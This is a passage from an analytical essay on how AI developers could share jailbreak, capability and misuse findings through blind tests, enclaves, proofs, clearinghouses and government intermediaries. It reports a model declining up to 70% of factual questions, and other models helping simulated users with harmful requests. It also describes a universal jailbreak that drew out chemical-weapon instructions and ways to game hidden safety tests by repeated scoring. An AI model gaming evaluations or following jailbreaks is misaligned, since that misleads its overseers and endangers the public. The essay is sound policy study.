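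At five submissions a day, 98 rounds take 20 days. There are 3⁵¹² possible sets of answers, so picking out one takes at least 812 yes-or-no questions. If the organisers had returned only a pass or a fail, the same search would have taken more than five months. The precision of the score can matter even more than the number of runs. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) showed that a log-loss score, reported precisely enough, can reveal every answer in one submission. A count of failures among 50 requests is much safer, because it can take only 51 values.

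Repeated testing can also make a model look safer than it is. When the organisers began to count images that Whitehill hadn't probed, he fell to 225th place. This can happen even if nobody cheats. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) proves that an automated search can raise its measured score without real improvement, even if the only feedback is which of two candidates did better. A developer that keeps adjusting its model until it passes may therefore produce a model that is safe only on that test.

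*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes someone who submits k random sets of answers to a hidden test of n yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that got at least half right, and takes a majority vote on each question. The resulting answers beat chance by an amount that grows roughly with √(k/n), even though they reflect no knowledge of the subject. This false gain doubles if k quadruples and halves if n does.

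Blum and Hardt propose releasing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. With a margin of ten percentage points, the recipient would see only about ten new scores, however often it ran the test. This limits the false gains well, but it wouldn't stop the halving search, because the recipient could make its model improve slightly whenever a guess was right.

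The discloser needs a firm limit on runs to stop that search. The recipient needs at least two runs, one to find the problem and one to check the fix. If each run gives only a pass or a fail, 256 of the 1,024 techniques remain possible after two. The discloser should also save some requests for the final run, following Whitehill's advice to judge contestants only on examples they have never had scored.

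### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without showing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. Your friend puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

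Modern versions work for almost any claim that a computer program can check. The prover runs the program on a secret input and publishes the result with a proof that the program produced it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Anyone can confirm that the total is 5 without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Similarly, someone who knows an input that makes software misbehave can prove that the flaw exists without revealing the input. In 2023, researchers used a tool called Cheesecloth to do this for known flaws in real software, including Heartbleed, which had exposed private data on many web servers.

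In March 2026, Google researchers and their co-authors used such a proof to announce an attack. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and similar currencies. The researchers withheld their circuits, the instructions the quantum computer would follow, but proved that they had circuits of a stated size that did the attack's main calculation correctly on 9,024 random inputs. This let people who rely on the cryptography judge how soon to replace it without giving attackers the circuits.

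Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits used bugs in the program that checked the circuits to forge a proof of a better result. It claimed a circuit with none of the most resource-intensive operations, where Google's best needed 2.1 million. Google's original software accepted the forgery, which was indistinguishable from a genuine proof. The bugs were in ordinary code, not in the mathematics of the proof. Google has since fixed them, and its scientific claims stand. A dishonest discloser could use similar bugs to sell a finding that it didn't have.

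The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, read the Google team's earlier papers and worked out circuits that needed similar resources. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, congratulated him and gave three reasons why secrets behind such proofs don't last. The announcement attracts more people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists helps them find it, and criminals learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details. Gidney, who had found the improved circuits, now thinks it would be better to publish. That makes more sense for his discovery than for most AI findings, because nobody yet has a quantum computer that can run the attack, whereas attackers could use a published jailbreak the same day.

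His second reason matches an objection that Stephenson and colleagues raised more than a year earlier, that the proven fact may itself be the secret. The case fits their objection but doesn't prove it, since Schrottenloher also had the team's papers to work from. They also pointed out that a buyer who wants to avoid getting an elephant instead of a forklift would have to ask a long series of yes-or-no questions, each answered with an expensive proof. A buyer that asked about every relevant property would learn the invention itself.

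AI models pose two further obstacles. To prove that a jailbreak works, the discloser would have to prove every step of the model's calculation, which Schnabl and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude slower than their method. The discloser would also need the weights of the recipient's model, which a rival won't hand over.

### Testing each other's models

Developers can also run their own tests on each other's models without any special technology. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each firm relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

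Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

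All these models are now out of date, but the arrangement has a clear advantage over a blind test because the testers read the answers. They can follow up a strange one and explain to the other firm what went wrong. But they sent their prompts through the other firm's service, so that firm could in principle have read them, and each firm learned about a competitor's weaknesses. Firms that trust each other can accept this for routine tests, while a developer that really wants to hide its method should use an enclave.

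### Matching the design to the finding

A score shows a developer that it has a problem but may not show how to fix it, which is a serious drawback for jailbreaks. If the recipient learns only that a secret jailbreak worked on 46 of 50 requests in a blind test, its testers may search for weeks without finding it, and attackers may find it first. The enclave could train the model against the jailbreak and release the repaired weights, but the recipient could then compare the old and new versions and work out much of the technique. These measures would hide the jailbreak from the company that most needs to know it, so the discloser should usually just send it.

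Blind tests suit dangerous-capability findings much better. In the earlier example, a model passed an exercise for network defenders only when it could take notes. An enclave could run the recipient's model with the secret method and report only the score. If the score is high, the recipient can strengthen its safeguards, limit access or delay the launch without knowing the method.

A blind test could also make a deal workable when it would otherwise depend on trust. In the capability-method example, a contract that allowed only safety tests let the firms agree on a price of 1.5, but the recipient could earn 6 by breaking it. In a blind test the recipient never gets the method, so the firms could agree on the same price without audits or large penalties. The score would still reveal that the capability was achievable, and the recipient might start looking for the method on its own. It would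 also want to repeat the test on every new model, and each run would reveal a little more.

Misuse reports need a different program, one that compares records. The discloser could load the payment cards and email addresses of customers it had banned, and the recipient could load its own customer list. The enclave would give the recipient a list of its accounts that matched. In the case of the fake restaurant reviews, the recipient would learn that a dozen of its accounts used a suspicious card, and neither firm would see the rest of the other's customers. A match doesn't prove wrongdoing, but the recipient could investigate it using its own records. The recipient could also cheat by loading invented customers to find out whom its rival had banned, so the enclave should limit the number of records and runs.

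For some cryptographic attacks, the discloser needs neither an enclave nor a formal proof to show that it has a working method. Suppose it can break a digital signature scheme. The recipient creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, and the discloser sends back the matching private key, which it could have found only by breaking the scheme. The recipient now knows to switch to a different scheme, and can do so without learning how the attack works.

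## Other reasons to withhold, and intermediaries run by people

Escrows and blind tests protect a developer from a rival that might take its finding without paying. But a developer may also keep quiet because it fears a lawsuit, bad publicity or a regulator, or because a contract forbids disclosure. Hardware that stops cheating would do little about these problems, but an organisation run by people can sometimes do more.

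### When a free report gets no answer

Findings from people who aren't competitors offer one test of Arrow's explanation. These findings often don't reach developers easily, even though the sender has no product to protect, which suggests that fear of expropriation isn't the main obstacle.

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at the address its bounty programme gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence that it had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

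The company may have fixed the problem without writing back, and only the sender has described what happened. The other channels weren't much better. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives inside Google's product, which were a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works, and the form says that submitting it does not guarantee action.

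Both men find jailbreaks themselves. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers and has found universal jailbreaks in every leading developer's models. They know the system first-hand, but they would benefit if developers paid more and demanded less secrecy. Anyone can check the contract terms they quote, but their account of developers' motives is mostly inference.

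These cases show that a finding can fail to reach a developer even when nobody has to worry about expropriation. They don't show how rivals treat each other, because a safety team at Google would probably answer a call from Anthropic more readily than an email from a stranger.

### Liability

A victim suing for negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a risk it should have foreseen. A report of that risk in the company's files makes this easier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A recipient might therefore prefer not to read a report, and a discloser might prefer not to write one, because it would show when the discloser learned that its model was vulnerable.

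A hypothetical example shows when this fear makes sense. Suppose a jailbreak, if left unfixed, has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that causes 500 units of damage. The victims would have a 10% chance of winning in court if the developer had never heard of the jailbreak, and a 50% chance if they could prove it had.

| What the developer does | Chance of attack | Victims' chance of winning | Expected payment |
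|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads the report | 2% | 10% | 1 |
| Reads it and does nothing | 2% | 50% | 5 |
| Reads it and repairs the model | 0.2% | 50% | 0.5 |

Ignoring the cost of the repair, reading the report lowers a developer's expected liability if the repair cuts the chance of an attack by a larger factor than the record raises the victims' chance of winning. In this example, the record makes victims five times as likely to win, so the repair must cut the chance of an attack by more than a factor of five. Liability should therefore discourage developers mainly from hearing about weaknesses they can't fix.

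Developers disagree with outside researchers about how many jailbreaks are like that. Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, fear of liability is usually a poor reason to ignore a jailbreak. It may be a stronger reason to avoid a dangerous-capability finding, since the only remedy might be to delay or withdraw a product.

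The evidence that liability keeps developers quiet is indirect. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI later backed away after public criticism. At least one developer cared enough about liability to ask legislators for protection, but that doesn't show that anyone there ignored a reported jailbreak. Ignoring reports would also be legally risky, because the sender could use a copy of the email to show that the developer had been warned.

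An escrow might make this problem worse. If the recipient's agent inspected a jailbreak and turned it down, the enclave would delete it, and the company could later argue that none of its staff had known about it. A court might not accept that argument, but a company that expected it to work would have less reason to buy the jailbreak and fix its model. A change in the law would be more useful. If the law brought the victims' chance of winning back down to 10% when a developer fixed its model quickly, a developer that read the report and did so would expect to pay only 0.1, a tenth of what it would expect to pay if it stayed ignorant.

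### Reputation and regulators

Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testers, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish, and can play down a problem by rating it minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this leads developers to understate severity. That is plausible, but having the incentive doesn't prove they do it, and developers have sometimes accepted embarrassment. Anthropic published several of its own jailbreaks, and when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both published unflattering results.

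Embarrassment could discourage a developer from giving a rival even a free warning. A developer that sends a competitor a jailbreak it found on its own model also admits that the model was vulnerable until recently. An escrow between two firms can't hide who sent the finding. An organisation with many members, or an enclave shared by many developers, could pass on the jailbreak without naming its source.

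Fear of regulators may be a stronger reason to withhold findings. The US government reportedly shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that drew out help with hacking. After that, a developer has good reason to hesitate before disclosing a serious jailbreak, especially to a recipient that might tell the government. An escrow can't stop the recipient from doing so once it has released the finding.

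But the shutdown also led to more openness. Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible way to receive reports, so it opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks against Fable 5 with unusually generous terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

### Secrecy terms in bug bounties

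OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but on much stricter terms. Each firm chooses the participants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms bar them from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

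Suppose a participant finds a jailbreak that works on Claude, GPT and Gemini and reports it to Anthropic. The terms don't clearly allow her to warn OpenAI or Google. Anthropic could warn them itself, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, or allow her to. The contract thus moves the decision about warning them from someone with no product to protect to a competitor of the firms at risk. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it passes such reports on.

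Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a jailbreak before the developer fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements go much further and mostly protect the firms' reputations. They point out that Anthropic has one set of terms for weapons and another for hacking, and attribute the difference to government pressure rather than the severity of the risk. A more charitable explanation is that instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous after the developer has repaired the model. That justifies keeping the instructions from the public, but not keeping the jailbreak from another developer whose model is vulnerable.

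Very strict terms can also backfire. Some researchers publish their jailbreaks on social media rather than sign, and Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate buyer pays well.

An escrow wouldn't free a researcher from her contract, since putting the jailbreak in an enclave for a second developer to inspect would probably count as disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest adding exceptions to the contract that let participants tell governments and other affected developers. These exceptions would take only a few sentences and would help more here than any hardware.

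### Competition law

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, so two developers that exchange information could attract attention from the authorities. In an April 2014 joint policy statement on cybersecurity, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission concluded that antitrust law should not hinder the legitimate sharing of cyber threat information between companies. Such information is usually technical, and very different from the prices and business plans that rivals might use to collude.

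The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or defenses against them, for security purposes. Many jailbreaks that help with hacking might qualify, but evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon probably wouldn't. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it only until September 30, 2026, so a developer should check that it is in force before relying on it.

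OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September 2026 that the company could work on safety with Anthropic and Google without an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to airlines' cooperation on safety. This is a company's opinion of its own conduct and wouldn't bind a court. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed the narrow exemption then before Congress, so they evidently saw some value in greater certainty. Their bill also covers information about losing control of AI systems. By September it had become part of an annual defence bill, though its chances of passing before the end of the year looked slim.

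The Frontier Model Forum's six members have been exchanging jailbreaks since 2025 without waiting for a new law, which suggests that competition law isn't much of an obstacle to sharing ordinary jailbreaks. Competition law may matter more for a dangerous-capability finding, which can reveal what an unreleased model can do and when its developer plans to launch it. If two firms agreed to delay their launches after sharing such a finding, a regulator might worry more about that agreement than about the finding.

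An escrow could help by releasing only the finding from the enclave, so that the firms couldn't also discuss launch dates. But it would also introduce prices and contracts between rivals, and a regulator might well be more suspicious of a sale to one competitor than of a free warning to everyone.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, an organisation run by people that would receive findings, grade them and pass them to the developers affected. It would have four functions:

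1. *Taking in reports.* It would accept jailbreaks all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
2. *Grading.* It would score each jailbreak on a common scale and ask outside specialists whether the dangerous answers are correct.
3. *Coordinating repairs.* It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period for repairs before anyone publishes. It could also host shared data for training filters.
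4. *Paying and publishing.* It would credit the finders, pay them from a fund to which developers contribute, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long repairs take.

The clearinghouse wouldn't sell a model of its own, so it would have little use for a jailbreak and little reason to keep one without paying. A finder could therefore show it everything before agreeing on a price, which largely solves Arrow's valuation problem. Its staff could also do things that an agent in an enclave can't, such as phone an expert or spend a month checking a difficult proof. And they could warn all the developers on the same day, so that one developer's fix wouldn't reveal the flaw to attackers before the others knew about it.

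The drawback is that people can't delete what they have read. Suppose 15 clearinghouse staff and specialists see a jailbreak, along with 40 people at each of six developers. If each of these 255 readers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 23%. With only four readers at each developer, the chance falls to about 4%. So the clearinghouse would have to limit access inside the developers as well as in its own office.

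The proposal is for reports from outsiders, but a common fund could also pay developers for their own findings. In the earlier example of a safeguard method, the discloser lost a net 3 for each rival that received it, so with five rivals it would lose 15. Each rival gained 5 from having a safer model and 3 from new customers, although it might not gain the 3 if every rival got the method. Even so, a fee of 4 from each rival would raise 20, enough to pay the discloser 15 or a little more. A clearinghouse could collect the fees in advance, so that no developer could wait for the others to pay.

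This wouldn't work for the method that brought out a dangerous but commercially useful capability, because the discloser needed at least 9 per rival and each rival would pay at most 8, or less if all its competitors were getting the method too.

### What software security already has

The clearinghouse has a precedent in the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has run since 1988. CERT/CC accepts reports of software flaws, helps the affected companies coordinate their repairs, and then publishes an advisory. A company can ask for time, but it can't keep the flaw secret forever. The prospect of publication pressures the company without amounting to blackmail, because the coordinator asks for a repair rather than money.

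Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing most software flaws, which gradually become harmless as people install the update. A jailbreak may keep working on downloadable models that nobody can recall. A coordinator might therefore have to withhold the details and publish only that a serious jailbreak existed and how quickly each developer fixed it. Concern for their reputations might then be enough to make the developers act.

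In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. It lets a researcher report a flaw once instead of looking for an address at each company. The tool is at an early stage and can't make a developer respond.

Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which they published after the government's intervention over Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework covers the same area. A scale helps two companies that disagree about a jailbreak see where they differ, but a developer that grades the reports it receives can still grade them too leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers could overrule the expert,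 but the developer would have to publish how often they did.

### Government testers, embedded evaluators and a standards body

Some outsiders already have access to developers' models before public release. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on versions with weaker safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found ways around the company's safeguards, which Anthropic then repaired.

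Testers who examine five competitors' models are well placed to notice when one technique works on several of them. There seems to be no public account of whether they may warn one developer about what they learned from another. CAISI's position is also fragile. It has no permanent legal standing, and one of its directors lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. A developer in such a dispute might be reluctant to give the government evidence of faults in its own model.

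Another approach is to place evaluators inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. These evaluators could find things that Anthropic would never have sent to anybody. But their job is to assess Anthropic's models, not to warn its rivals, and a redaction might remove the detail a rival would need. An evaluator with people inside two developers could discover that one had fixed a weakness the other still had, and be unable to tell the second developer about it.

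The planned standards body would be the most ambitious of these intermediaries. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would vet models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). FINRA is the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had first wanted a federal role, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support.

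The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set rules for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. Mandatory incident reports could bring it many findings, but its planners had not announced what enforcement powers it would have. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that the planners were still debating whether the body should test models itself. They didn't expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared that the standards would shut competitors out. The three firms don't seem to have announced a launch as of early December.

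In the meantime, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House on September 29, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors will presumably see some findings too, but each will work for the company that pays it.

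| Intermediary | Who sees the finding | Who can block its spread | The intermediary's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed clearinghouse | Its staff, outside specialists, affected developers and governments | The clearinghouse, for a limited period; no single developer | Needs developers' money and a steady supply of serious jailbreaks |
| CERT/CC, including reports sent through FLARE-AI | Its staff and the affected companies | CERT/CC, until it publishes; no single company | Needs companies to cooperate and researchers to trust it |
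| CAISI | Government testers and the developer | The government, and a developer that stops volunteering | Needs access to models and political support |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | The evaluators and Anthropic | Anthropic, by narrow redactions | Needs continued access and a reputation for independence |
| Planned standards body | Undecided | Undecided | Its founders compete with the firms it may assess |

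The clearinghouse and CERT/CC are better suited to handling jailbreak reports than the other organisations, because their main purpose is to pass on warnings and no single company can stop them from doing so. None of these organisations compensates a developer for losing a competitive lead, though a clearinghouse with a large enough fund could.

### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

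The US government acted as the intermediary when Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses. The firms reported the weaknesses to the government, then consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", as Anthropic put it in the joint statement.

The public learned of the discoveries piecemeal. On Wednesday, December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist quantum computers. The NSA cited private disclosures by AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call the same day, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

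Official statements differed on how serious the threat was. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in another statement that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing unrelated results about post-quantum cryptography two days earlier.

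On Thursday the Financial Times reported that the two AI firms were behind the discoveries. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discoveries were new and valid but posed no immediate threat. By then there were rumours that someone had broken the codes that protect banks, and the price of Bitcoin had plunged. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that "People don't need to hoard food".

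Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on Saturday, December 5, alongside one from the director of national intelligence. They said that the weaknesses had always existed and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They also said that they had tightened security around their most capable models and would move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They defended this kind of testing, arguing that "American labs are not the only research labs" and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

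Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the firms nor the government have named the affected algorithms or explained whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely. Outsiders also don't know whether the two firms found the same weakness, how much detail each gave the government, or whether either firm showed the other its method. The firms may have discussed their findings in detail, or they may have agreed on the wording of the statement without discussing the mathematics. Google, Apple and Microsoft supported the government's warning, but they may have seen only the warning itself.

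The danger that criminals or hostile governments would use the methods is enough to explain why the firms withheld them from everybody, so their silence isn't evidence for Arrow's paradox. Nothing in the public record suggests that either firm feared being copied by the other or wanted to be paid. Most people who rely on the cryptography don't need the methods, because they can protect themselves by switching to the new standards.

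With the government as the intermediary, neither firm had to trust the other with its discovery. Officials who heard from both could, in principle, have told them whether they had found the same thing. But the government had its own interests. It protects American secrets and spies on other countries, and a weakness in widely used cryptography is useful for spying. Nothing suggests that these interests delayed the warning, but a developer in another country might reasonably hesitate to use the same intermediary.

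An enclave could have done part of the job, comparing the two firms' attacks, without showing either method to anyone. Each firm could have loaded a working attack, and the program could have tested both against the same set of algorithms and reported only whether they broke the same ones. If one firm's attack had broken an algorithm that the other's didn't, the second firm would have learned that it had more to replace.
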